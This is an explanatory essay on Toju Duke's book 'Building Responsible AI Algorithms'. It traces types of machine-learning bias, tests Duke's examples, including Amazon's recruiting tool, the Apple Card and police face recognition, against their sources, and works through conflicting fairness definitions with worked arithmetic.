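# Toju Duke on fairness and bias mitigation in "Building Responsible AI Algorithms"

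## What is the book, and where does it say bias comes from?

Toju Duke's *Building Responsible AI Algorithms*, published by Apress on 17 August 2023, is a 190-page guide for people who build machine-learning systems. It is also meant for people who want to know how algorithms do unintended harm, and for policy makers drafting rules for automated decisions. Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and they sometimes learn to treat one group of people worse than another, which is what "bias" usually means in this field. Duke sets out a "Responsible AI framework", a set of processes to apply at each stage of a system's life, from defining the problem to releasing the product. This account is based on the book's published contents list, the openings of its chapters, and Duke's summaries in interviews.

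Duke came to the subject from marketing. She spent ten years at Google, mostly on advertising products and Google Travel. In Future Medicine's *Responsible AI: an interview with Toju Duke* (2023), she said she spent the last two as a programme manager in Google Research. A biography at the bookseller Schweitzer Online lists three years of work on responsible AI. The figures may differ only because they count from different starting points, since in an earlier interview with Silicon Republic she described joining the responsible AI team for a fifth of her time and then moving over on a six-month assignment. She also founded Diverse AI, a non-profit that works to bring under-represented groups into the field. In a later podcast interview with Pilkevich, *Toju Duke on Why Responsible AI Is a Business Strategy*, she explained that it is now planning a dataset of five million images of communities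 that existing collections mostly miss.

At Google she worked with the team behind LaMDA, a language model (a model trained on text to predict and produce text) built for conversation. She and several dozen colleagues wrote *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), in which they scored the model on safety. Their safety objectives included not creating or reinforcing unfair bias. Making the model bigger improved its conversation but did much less for its safety. They improved safety by paying crowdworkers to label responses and using the labels to train a filter. In The Record's *Trying to wring the bias out of AI algorithms*, Duke described her side of the work, saying that before release the team ran benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) to see, for instance, whether LaMDA referred to a nurse as "he" or "her".

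The book's ten chapters cover, in order, responsibility, AI principles, data, fairness, safety, human-in-the-loop, explainability, privacy, robustness and AI ethics. Chapter 4 gives the definitions of fairness and the types of bias, but much of the material on fairness is in other chapters. In chapter 3, Duke covers the diversity of raters, the people paid to label data, and the use of synthetic data. Chapter 5's list of AI harms, which matches the lists researchers use for language models, begins with discrimination, hate speech and exclusion. Chapter 6 has a case study on who labels online comments as toxic, and chapter 8 has a passage on trade-offs between privacy and fairness. The methods for reducing bias are in chapter 9, which is nominally about keeping systems stable and secure, so a builder who read only the fairness chapter would miss them.

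### The basic terms

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses a loan-approval system as its running example, which is useful for defining the basic terms. A bank records past borrowers' income, occupation and debts, and whether each borrower paid the loan back. Those records are the training data. The label is the answer attached to each example, in this case "paid back" or "did not pay back". The model is the program that training produces. It takes in a new applicant's details and puts out a score, which the bank turns into a yes or a no.

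A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which people should not be treated worse. Deleting it from the records does not guarantee fair treatment, because another feature can act as a proxy, or stand-in, for it. The usual proxy is a postcode. Duke gave Silicon Republic the example of mortgage software that rated people lower for living in certain postcodes.

The model can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a wrong "yes", here a loan to someone who does not repay. A false negative is a wrong "no", a refusal to someone who would have repaid. Lenders worry more about the former and applicants about the latter. (This depends on what "yes" means. If a model predicts who will commit a crime, "yes" means high risk, and it is the false positive that hurts the person under judgment.)

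### Six types of bias

Chapter 4 lists historical, representation, measurement, aggregation, evaluation and deployment bias, roughly following the order in which a system is built. Duke's summary for Future Medicine covers all six in a few sentences and gives examples of only the first two, so the fuller explanations below come mostly from Suresh and Guttag.

Historical bias exists in the world, past or present, before anyone collects data, so even accurate data can lead to a harmful model. One example is word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program derives from large bodies of text to represent the meanings of words. In them, "nurse" sits close to words for women and "engineer" close to words for men. Embeddings built from one decade's text carry that decade's stereotypes. Duke's own examples are the gender pay gap and the Apple Card.

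Representation bias enters when builders choose whom to collect data about and when they collect it. They may pick the wrong population, for example by using data from Boston to build a model for Indianapolis. They may pick the right population but have few examples of some group within it. If 5% of the adults in a medical dataset are pregnant, the model has little data about pregnancy to learn from. The sample may also be skewed, because hospitals only have test results for people who seemed ill enough to test.

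Duke's example here is an image search for "CEO", which, she said, "always comes up with white male results". The gender bias was real in July 2013, when women made up 11% of the people in Google's top 100 images for "CEO" but 27% of American chief executives, according to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015). CEO was one of the worse cases; for nearly half of the 45 occupations in the study, women's share of the images was within five percentage points of their share of the jobs. By the time Duke spoke, "always" was out of date. In a paper presented in 2022, another University of Washington team reported that a search for "CEO" returned women in line with the employment statistics. Adding "United States" to the query lowered their share again, so Google had only partly fixed the problem. Both teams counted gender and not race, so their figures cannot be used to check what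 Duke said about race.

It is also a less clear example of representation bias than it looks. A perfectly representative search in 2013 would have shown 27% women, not 50%, so only the gap between 11% and 27% is under-representation. The rest reflects who runs companies, which is historical bias. Search results are also an output, so counting them does not show whether the shortfall came from the pictures available or from the ranking. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, is a clearer example. Suresh and Guttag report that about 45% of its images came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and that a model trained on it did significantly worse at recognising some categories, such as bridegrooms, in pictures from Pakistan or India.

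Measurement bias arises when builders choose and record features and labels. They can rarely record the thing they care about, so they record a proxy, which may be more accurate for some people than for others. Suppose a company judges factory workers by the number of errors its inspectors observe, and inspects one site more strictly than the rest. Inspectors will record more errors at that site, which will then seem to justify inspecting it even more. Duke describes this type of bias as "incorrect labelling of the datasets", which is too narrow, because the comparison between sites would be unfair even if every error were genuine and correctly recorded.

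Aggregation bias arises when builders fit one model to groups for whom the same input means different things. Researchers studying Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago hired community members to interpret the posts, and found that some phrases that look like threats were lyrics by a local rapper. A general-purpose model of Twitter language would misclassify these phrases.

Evaluation bias occurs at the testing stage. If a benchmark contains few members of some group, a model can fail on them and still score well. Dark-skinned women appear in only 4.4% of the images in IJB-A, a facial analysis benchmark, so a system that got all of those images wrong would lose 4.4 percentage points of overall accuracy. Reporting a single average also hides differences in performance between groups.

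Deployment bias appears after release, when people use a system for something other than what its builders designed and tested it for. For example, courts have set sentence lengths based partly on scores meant to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

The type of bias matters because a fix for one type may not work for another. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with a hypothetical. A medical researcher finds that a heart-attack model misses more cases in women than in men and adds more records of women who had heart attacks. The model improves because the original data had too few women. A colleague tries the same fix on a hiring model that rates women as unsuitable, adding more women's CVs, but nothing changes. The labels in the hiring data came from prejudiced human ratings, so adding more of the same data added more of the same prejudice.

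### Where the list comes from

Duke credits the six types to the Centre for Critical Race and Digital Studies, where she found the list, rather than to the people who devised it. NYU Steinhardt's *Understanding Algorithmic Discrimination* describes the Centre as a network of scholars of colour working on race and technology, affiliated with a New York University institute. The list appears in the Center for Critical Race + Digital Studies' *Types of Bias*, a short teaching text posted under the name of Djap (2022), which presents the six types as refinements that data scientists had made. Those data scientists are evidently Suresh and Guttag, whose framework first appeared in January 2019. An earlier version of their framework has the same six names in the same order, and the Center's text follows its definitions closely.

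The final version of Suresh and Guttag's paper, published in 2021, lists seven sources of harm. It adds learning bias, which arises when choices about how to train a model widen the differences in how well it works for different people. One of their examples is differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can reveal about any single person in its data. It does so partly by reducing the influence of unusual examples, so the model gets worse for under-represented groups. Another is compression, in which engineers shrink a model to save computing power and the model keeps mostly what it learned about the most common cases.

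Duke's book came out two years after that version, but it still lists six sources of bias. Chapter 8 covers learning bias under another name, in a section headed "Differential Privacy and Fairness Tradeoffs", but chapter 4 does not include it with the other sources.

Suresh and Guttag also write the whole process as a chain of functions, with each bias located in a particular part. Let $X$ and $Y$ be what the builder would ideally know about people, such as how reliable they are with money and whether they would repay. Historical bias lies in $X$ and $Y$ themselves. A function $s$ samples some people from the population, and representation bias lies in $s$. Functions $r$ and $t$ turn $X$ and $Y$ into recorded stand-ins, $X'$ and $Y'$, and measurement bias lies in $r$ and $t$. Training produces a function $f$ that predicts $Y'$ from $X'$. Aggregation bias lies in the assumption behind $f$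 that the relation between $X'$ and $Y'$ is the same for every group, and learning bias lies in how training optimises $f$. Then $k$ scores $f$ on test data, and evaluation bias lies in $k$ and the test data. Finally, $h$ turns a prediction into a decision, often through a person, and deployment bias lies in $h$.

### "Algorithmic" and "societal" bias

In the Future Medicine interview, Duke adds a simpler division of bias into two kinds. Algorithmic bias, "also known as 'data bias'", is bias in the datasets that algorithms are trained on. Societal bias is people's conscious and unconscious prejudices, norms and assumptions. She then gives the six types as varieties of algorithmic bias.

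Aggregation bias comes from using one model where several were needed, evaluation bias from the tests, and deployment bias from what people do with the finished product. None of these has to be in the training data.

The division also leaves out bias that comes from the choice of model or of training objective (the quantity that training tries to minimise or maximise). In a made-up example, two candidate models are applied to 1,000 people, 900 from one group and 100 from another. Model A is wrong about 5% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller, which makes 45 + 40 = 85 errors. Model B is wrong about 8% and 15%, which makes 72 + 15 = 87. On the same data, an objective that counts all errors equally favours A, though A is far worse for the smaller group, while an objective that averages the two groups' error rates favours B, at 11.5% against 22.5%.

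Abeba Birhane, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, lists this kind of objective among several sources of bias in training, along with the type of model and the way engineers tune its settings, and criticises the habit of treating data as the "sole culprit". The text that Duke credits, from the Center for Critical Race + Digital Studies, has a category for such bias, which Duke's two-way division omits. Before listing the six types, the Center gives an older division into pre-existing, technical and emergent bias, which goes back to Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum in 1996. The Center describes technical bias as entering through "the modeling decisions the data scientists make".

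In Duke's defence, the effects of data and training objective are hard to separate in practice. If the example above had 500 people from each group, Model A would make 225 errors and Model B 115, so the plain objective would favour B. Better data would then have fixed a problem that did not come from data alone. Suresh and Guttag say much the same about learning bias. Duke has since described a case that her division does not cover. On Pilkevich's podcast, she recalled Google's Gemini producing a picture of a Black man when someone asked about the first pope. She attributed this to the team's efforts to reduce bias, which had "turned into a different form of bias".

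Historical bias is both a data bias and a societal one. Duke files it under data, but her example, the pay gap, is a fact about society, and the Center for Critical Race + Digital Studies notes that "societal bias" is another name for pre-existing bias. The categories overlap because "societal" describes where a bias started and "data" describes how it reached the model. A builder who takes "data bias" to mean a fault in the dataset will look for wrong labels and missing groups, but historical bias can be present without either.

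## Do the book's examples of biased systems hold up?

In the book, Duke opens chapter 4, on fairness, with Amazon's recruiting tool, and chapter 3, on data, with a collection of photographs called 80 Million Tiny Images. She discusses the Apple Card, a wrongful arrest in Detroit and the bias tests on LaMDA in talks and interviews. All five cases are real, but Duke sometimes misdescribes the cause, and a builder who accepted her explanation could fix the wrong thing.

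### Amazon's recruiting tool

In the opening of chapter 4, which O'Reilly's online library previews, Duke writes that Amazon scrapped its recruiting tool in 2018 and that the tool had learned from ten years of applications, mostly from men. This is close to the original Reuters story, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which was based on interviews with five people who knew the project. The date is slightly off, because the story came out in 2018 but Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

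The team began work in 2014 and built 500 models, each for a particular job and location. The models learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from past CVs, and the tool gave each candidate between one and five stars. Nearly all the applicants for technical jobs listed skills such as programming languages, so the models learned to give those skills little weight, and scores depended more on other words. CVs scored higher if they contained verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". They scored lower if they contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", or named either of two all-women's colleges. Amazon noticed the problem by 2015 and edited the models to ignore those terms, but people on the project told Dastin that this didn't rule out other discriminatory patterns. Even a word like "executed", which doesn't refer to sex, had worked as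 a proxy for it.

A mostly male applicant pool does not fully explain why a hiring model would penalize the word "women's" on a CV. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply to a company, and it hires 10% of each. The word then does not help predict who gets hired, so a model trained to predict hiring should not learn to penalize it. For the penalty to appear, either the company must have hired women at a lower rate, or the model must score CVs by their similarity to past ones, so that anything rare counts against the candidate.

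Dastin did not report what label Amazon used. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman favoured the resemblance explanation and suggested that the women's colleges lost points because few of Amazon's engineers had attended them. If that is right, adding more women's CVs might have helped, but it would not have if the labels came from prejudiced hiring decisions.

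Duke's later account, in her interview with The Record, strays much further from Dastin's report. She said that Amazon trained the tool on "male college data", that it recognised only male colleges and male names, and that it always dropped women's CVs. Dastin's report mentions no male colleges or male names, and it describes a tool that penalised particular words, not one that rejected every woman. Duke may have been misremembering the report's mention of two women's colleges.

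Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, with results that were close to random, and executives lost hope in it. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they looked at its recommendations. It is therefore unclear whether the tool kept any woman from getting a job.

### 80 Million Tiny Images

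In O'Reilly's preview, Duke opens Chapter 3 by saying that MIT built this dataset in 2006 using nouns from WordNet, a large database of English words. That is right, except that New York University was also involved. The builders searched for each noun on internet search engines and used it as the label for the pictures they collected. The dataset had 79 million images, each only 32 pixels square, in about 76,000 categories. Nearly a quarter of the images showed people.

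The 80 Million Tiny Images dataset took its labels from WordNet, which contains slurs. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) reported finding racial and misogynistic slurs among the labels. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* describes nearly 2,000 images labelled with the N-word, labels such as "rape suspect" and "child molester", and photographs taken up women's skirts without their consent. In the week of 29 June 2020, the creators took the dataset offline, apologised, and asked other researchers to delete their copies. They explained in a statement, which The Next Web (2020) reprinted, that they could not clean the dataset because there were too many images and people could hardly make out what was in them.

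Duke told The Record that scholars had used Tiny Images for "about five years" before anyone found the problem, but it was about fourteen. Her more important mistake was using the dataset, in her interview with Silicon Republic, to illustrate how human labellers' biases get into data. No human labellers chose those labels. The creators blamed their automated collection procedure, so hiring more diverse raters would have made no difference unless someone had also asked them to review the results. Reading the 76,000 nouns used as labels would have caught the slurs, and although tedious, it would have been far easier than checking 79 million pictures.

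The withdrawal did not fix the underlying source, WordNet. Prabhu and Birhane found that Tencent ML-Images, another large dataset based on WordNet, still had at least 315 categories of a kind that ImageNet's curators had judged impossible to show in a picture, including "bad person" and "orphan". *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) adds that a label's meaning can change with social norms, so even a careful review would need repeating. CIFAR-10, a small benchmark drawn from Tiny Images, avoids the worst of these problems because its creators relabelled the pictures.

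### The Apple Card

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him a limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple replied that he had also received much better terms than his wife. Within days, Goldman Sachs, which made the lending decisions, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

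In an August 2023 interview with Future Medicine, Duke used the Apple Card case as her example of historical bias. She said that women got less credit than their partners despite having the same income and credit score. The New York State Department of Financial Services had published contrary findings more than two years earlier. According to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the spouses who complained typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage. In others, one spouse had several credit cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card.

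The department also analysed the bank's decisions on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch until the first complaints. It used regression, a statistical method, to estimate whether sex made a difference among otherwise similar applicants. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The department found no evidence that the bank had deliberately treated women differently, and no evidence of unlawful "disparate impact", in which a seemingly neutral rule produces unequal results for a protected group. It did criticise the bank for poor customer service and for not making clear to people how it set their credit limits.

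This does not show that credit scoring is fair in general. The department itself warned that scores can perpetuate past discrimination even when lenders obey the law. For example, payday lenders typically do not report repaid loans, but unpaid ones often end up on credit reports, so people with little access to ordinary banks can damage their scores with these loans but not improve them. A regression that compares women and men with the same credit score cannot detect bias in the score itself. Duke's category may therefore still fit consumer lending, but her description of the Apple Card is wrong, and the case is weak evidence that the category fits.

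### Facial recognition

Face recognition software does two jobs. In one-to-one matching, it compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person, for example to unlock a phone. In a one-to-many search, it compares one photograph with a database and returns possible matches. Police use this kind of search to look for suspects. A false positive, or false match, occurs when the software matches photographs of two different people.

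Duke's main example of the harm this can do is Robert Williams, whose case she included in a 2023 lecture described in the University of Birmingham's *AI can improve lives, but only if it's built responsibly*. In the winter of 2020, Detroit police handcuffed Williams outside his home in front of his wife and daughters, after a computer matched him to images from a surveillance camera. He spent 30 hours in jail, according to Masters of Scale's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini wants AI to see everyone*. Walker (2024) recounts that when detectives finally showed him a photograph of the suspect, he held it next to his face, and it was clearly a different man. Williams sued, and the city settled in 2024. The Sanford School of Public Policy's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini algorithmic bias and AI justice* mentions Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police arrested her after another face recognition error.

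Duke told Silicon Republic that such accusations happen because the algorithm "has been built on insufficient data". That may explain the false match but not the arrest. A match is supposed to be a lead for someone to check, and anyone who compared the picture with Williams could have seen the mistake. Better training data would make false matches rarer, but police would still need to check every match.

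The best-known evidence that these errors affect some groups more than others comes from a 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, all from databases held by the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. The mugshot records included each person's race, but the other collections recorded only country of birth. For those, the researchers used 24 countries in seven regions that had seen relatively little long-distance immigration, where birthplace might be a reasonable proxy for race (NIST, 2019). *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reproduces the institute's announcement that a majority of the algorithms performed differently for different groups.

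The disparity sounds worse as a ratio than as an absolute rate. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* acknowledges that some algorithms made false matches up to 100 times as often as the baseline for people born in East Africa. But it stresses that nearly all the rates outside Somalia were below 1%, and that only 4 of the 116 algorithms tested on US mugshots went above 1% for any group. The association represents the industry, so it has an interest in this framing, but the figures are useful.

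A false match rate below 1% may be tolerable for one-to-one matching but may not be for a police search, which makes many more comparisons. If each comparison had a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a search through 19 million photographs would produce about 19 false matches.

#### Has it improved by "not more than 5%"?

In the interview with The Record, almost five years after the NIST study, Duke said that progress since then was small: "it's not more than 5%, and it's not measurable." She did not say what the 5% was a percentage of. Her supporting example was about Amazon's Alexa, not face recognition. Alexa had told someone there was no match on the day of a women's World Cup game.

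The second half of her remark is wrong, because NIST does measure this. In 2022 it published a method for summarising demographic differences, and the table on its *FRTE Demographics* page, last updated in March 2025, has indicators of how error rates vary by age, sex and race.

There is also some evidence that the best algorithms have improved by a lot more than 5%. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* covers NIST results from September 2022 in which an algorithm from the company Idemia had nearly identical false match rates across demographic groups. This was the company's own announcement about its own product, and it concerned one-to-one matching, so it says little about the average system or about police searches. (In May 2026 NIST also found shrinking gaps among the newest algorithms that estimate a person's age from a photograph,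 as Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* relates, but that is a different task.)

The tools police use can be much worse. In late 2025 the UK government released tests by the National Physical Laboratory of the search tool attached to the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. The tests measured the false positive identification rate, which is how often a search returns a match for someone who is not in the database. Whoever runs such a tool sets how similar two faces must be to count as a match, and a lower setting produces more matches, both right and wrong. At a lower setting, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was particularly high for Black women.

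Those ratios, 100 to 1 and nearly 140 to 1, are at least as large as the highest ones from 2019, but they aren't directly comparable because the two studies tested different tasks on different populations. They also apply to only one algorithm at one setting, and the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC) noted that the findings did not cover other systems on trial. Still, the APCC said the tool had an "in-built bias" and that police seemed to have used it without adequate safeguards.

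Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the technology's bias had been known about for more than a year, and that forces successfully argued against a measure to address it because the more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in the week before its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

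The Home Office replied that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias" and that police would begin testing it in early 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The phrase means that any differences between groups in the test were small enough to be due to chance, so it is more reassuring the more people the laboratory tested.

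Duke's figure is therefore unsupported, and it probably understates how much the best software has improved. Her broader complaint that the problem persists was fair, at least for the system British police were using almost two years after she spoke.

#### Google and Microsoft

Duke also told Verdict that Google and Microsoft had to retract facial recognition software because it misidentified people with darker skin. Verdict's own article describes more limited withdrawals. Google stopped selling facial recognition through its cloud service but kept using it in Pixel phones, Nest devices and Google Photos. In 2022 Microsoft removed a feature that guessed a person's mood, gender and age, after finding inaccuracies and racial bias, but kept it in an app for people with impaired vision.

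Guessing someone's mood or age is a different task from recognising who they are, and a system can be bad at one and good at the other. Microsoft's withdrawal is therefore not evidence about the kind of error that led to Williams's arrest. Neither company gave up the technology altogether. The article supports only the narrower claim that both restricted what they offered to outside customers.

### Pronouns and professions in language models

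In her interview with The Record, Duke described two kinds of test for LaMDA. One checks whether the model uses "he" or "her" for a nurse, and the other counts how often women, men and non-binary people appear in its output. Researchers were running both kinds of test on language models at the time.

Winogender is a common pronoun test. In the sentence "The nurse told the patient that his shift was ending," the word "his" must refer to the nurse, since patients do not have shifts. A model that relies on the stereotype that nurses are women may pick the patient instead. Researchers test the model on many such sentences with different pronouns and compare its accuracy when the correct answer fits the stereotype with its accuracy when it does not.

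Duke co-authored one of the papers that used it, *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021). The team reported that their model got 71.7% of the sentences right, against 64.2% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-3. It scored 70.8% on sentences with "he" and 72.5% on sentences with "she". It scored 71.7% whether or not the answer fitted the stereotype, and the team believed this was the first time a model had closed that gap.

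GLaM looked much less fair on a different test. The researchers had it continue phrases such as "She was very..." 800 times each and counted the descriptive words. "Pretty" was the word most associated with "she" and was not in the top ten for "he". So GLaM could work out who a pronoun referred to without relying on stereotypes, but it still produced them when it wrote freely. A builder who ran only the pronoun test would have missed this.

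A later Google model, PaLM, scored 79.4% on Winogender with one worked example and 84.7% with four, according to *AlexaTM 20B* (2022). These overall scores show that the model was better at the task, but not whether it was equally good for men and women.

The profession tests work by looking at probabilities. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, researchers gave the model phrases such as "The detective was a" and compared the probability that the next word would be male, such as "man", with the probability that it would be female. For 83% of 388 occupations, the male word was more likely. They summarised the result as an average over the $n$ occupations:

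$$\frac{1}{n}\sum \log\frac{P(\text{female}\mid\text{context})}{P(\text{male}\mid\text{context})}$$

A score of zero would mean no lean on average, and a negative score means a lean towards men. GPT-3 scored −1.11. If the logarithm is natural, male words were typically about three times as likely as female ones. When the researchers changed the phrase to "The competent detective was a", and did the same for the other jobs, the average fell to −2.14, which on the same assumption makes male words about eight and a half times as likely. With "incompetent", the average was −1.15, almost the same as with no adjective.

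An average like this can hide bias. If a model strongly associates half of all jobs with men and the other half with women, the two halves cancel out and the score is zero. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), about DeepMind's model Gopher, therefore also averages the size of each job's bias regardless of direction. It found that bigger models were not consistently more or less biased. The results also depended on the choice of gender words and on small changes in the phrase, such as replacing "was" with "is", so a single score from one of these tests means little without the exact wording used.

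The paper's discussion of bias gives no scores for LaMDA on these tests, but it does explain why they were needed. LaMDA's safety filter judged one response at a time. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that a model might hardly ever refer to women as CEOs in conversations about management, even though no individual response broke a rule. Detecting that pattern would require counting across many responses.

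All of these models date from 2020 to 2022, so their scores don't show how current models behave. A good pronoun score also wouldn't show that a model was safe to use for rating CVs, as Amazon intended. A more direct test would be to give the model identical CVs under men's and women's names and compare the ratings.

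## How does the book define fairness, and can a model meet every definition?

Testing a hiring model with identical CVs under men's and women's names assumes one of many definitions of fairness, that changing a person's apparent sex should not change the result. Duke lists ten definitions in chapter 4. Five of them compare a model's decisions or errors across groups: demographic parity, conditional statistical parity, equalized odds, equal opportunity and treatment equality. Test fairness is about whether a score means the same thing for each group. The other four are counterfactual fairness, fairness in relational domains, and fairness through either awareness or unawareness.

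The list evidently comes from Mehrabi and colleagues' *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019), which numbers the same ten definitions in the same order as Duke's chapter. Two authors are unlikely to have arrived at that order separately, because it has no obvious logic. Both put demographic parity third, for example, and the closely related conditional statistical parity tenth. Mehrabi and colleagues gathered the definitions from other papers, and one of the names, "test fairness", was already out of date. Chouldechova used it in the 2016 version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* but used the more common term, "calibration", in the 2017 revision.

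### What each definition compares

In the formulas below, $Y$ is a person's true label (1 for "qualified", 0 for "unqualified"), $\hat{Y}$ is the label the model predicts, and $A$ is the person's group.

Demographic parity compares decisions. The model must say "yes" to the same share of each group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=0)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=1)$$

US employment regulators use a looser version, the "four-fifths rule", under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Conditional statistical parity also compares groups' selection rates, but only among people who share some legitimate characteristic, such as a relevant degree.

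Equalized odds compares errors. Hardt and colleagues introduced it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016):

$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=0,Y=y)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=1,Y=y),\quad y\in\{0,1\}$$

For $y=1$ this is the true-positive rate, the share of qualified people the model accepts. For $y=0$ it is the false-positive rate, the share of unqualified people it accepts. Equal opportunity, from the same paper, drops the condition on false positives. Treatment equality compares the ratio of false negatives to false positives across groups.

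Test fairness is about what a score means. Among people with the same score $S$, the same share of each group should turn out to be qualified:

$$P(Y=1\mid S=s,A=0)=P(Y=1\mid S=s,A=1)\quad\text{for every } s$$

Predictive parity, a related condition that is not on the list, applies to the final decisions. It requires that, among the people the model accepts, the same share of each group be qualified. Test fairness does not guarantee this, although Chouldechova wrote that it did in a first draft, then corrected the error in the 2017 revision. Suppose a bank accepts everyone with a score of 60% or 90%, and both scores are accurate for both groups. If one group's accepted applicants are split evenly between the two scores, 75% of them are qualified, compared with 60% in the other group if its accepted applicants all scored 60%.

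Two definitions concern individuals. Under fairness through awareness, similar people should get similar predictions, so someone must decide which similarities matter. Fairness in relational domains also accounts for people's social and organisational connections.

Under counterfactual fairness, a prediction is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Testing this takes more than swapping the name on a CV, because a person of the other sex might also have gone to a different college or taken different career breaks. Working out those effects requires a causal model of how group membership affects everything else. Stanford MSE 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter of course notes, points out that there is no causal model of race in American criminal justice that everyone would accept. It also describes an objection from the academics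 Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu, who argue that race partly consists of things like neighbourhood and schooling, so changing someone's race while holding those fixed describes a person who doesn't exist.

### Postcodes and fairness through unawareness

The remaining definition, fairness through unawareness, requires only that the model not use the protected attribute. It is the easiest to check, since a builder can read the list of inputs. US law requires credit-scoring models to meet it.

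Duke's example of mortgage software that marked people down for their postcodes shows why leaving out sensitive attributes is not enough to make a model fair. She told Silicon Republic that people from poorer backgrounds were rejected more often and offered smaller loans. Mehrabi and colleagues use the same example to show that a lender that considers postcodes can discriminate by race without recording it if people of different races live in different areas.

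Stanford MSE 125 simulates this with 5,000 imaginary people in two groups, with true "yes" rates of 49.9% and 60.4%. A model given people's groups predicted those same rates on average, a gap of 10.5 percentage points. A second model was given only a stand-in for postcode, which depended partly on group and partly on ability to repay, and it predicted 47.8% and 62.5%. Hiding the groups therefore widened the gap to 14.7 points, but this will not always happen. If the second model had also been given people's ability to repay, it would have relied less on postcode and the gap would have been smaller than 10.5 points.

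Leaving out an attribute can also harm the people the omission is meant to protect. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) modelled diabetes risk using survey data on 18,000 American adults and assumed that screening is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1.5%. A model that used age and body mass index but not race underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would have had a screening whose drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

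### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 50 are qualified in A and 20 in B. A model accepts 40 qualified and 10 unqualified people from A, and 16 qualified and 16 unqualified people from B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share of applicants who are qualified) | 50% | 20% |
| True-positive rate | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 16/80 = 20% |
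| Share of applicants accepted | 50/100 = 50% | 32/100 = 32% |
| Share of accepted people who are qualified | 40/50 = 80% | 16/32 = 50% |
| False negatives ÷ false positives | 10/10 = 1 | 4/16 = 0.25 |

The model meets equalized odds, and therefore equal opportunity. It fails demographic parity and the four-fifths rule, because 32% is only 64% of 50%. It also fails treatment equality and predictive parity. An employer who noticed the failure of predictive parity would have reason to trust the model's "yes" less for people from B.

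The model could meet demographic parity only by creating another failure, a higher false-positive rate for B. To accept 50 people from B, it would have to take 18 more, but only 4 of the people it rejected are qualified. At least 14 of the additions would be unqualified, which would raise the false-positive rate from 20% to at least 37.5%. Even a perfect model would fail demographic parity, since it would accept 50 people from A and 20 from B. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes this as a known flaw of demographic parity whenever the true answer is correlated with group.

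### Why the definitions conflict

The conflict in the example comes from the base rates. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, and let TPR and FPR be its true-positive and false-positive rates. The share of the group that the model accepts is

$$p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}$$

If both error rates are the same for A and B but $p$ differs, the acceptance rates match only when TPR equals FPR. Such a model accepts unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones, so it is useless for choosing between them.

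Predictive parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. Write PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of accepted people who are qualified, and FNR for the false-negative rate, which is 1 − TPR. For every unqualified person accepted, the model accepts $\text{PPV}/(1-\text{PPV})$ qualified ones. Counting the same people by base rate and error rate, and rearranging, gives Chouldechova's identity:

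$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

For A, the false-positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%. For B to have the same PPV of 80% and the same true-positive rate, its false-positive rate would have to be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. The model would then accept 4 unqualified people from B instead of 16, and equalized odds would fail.

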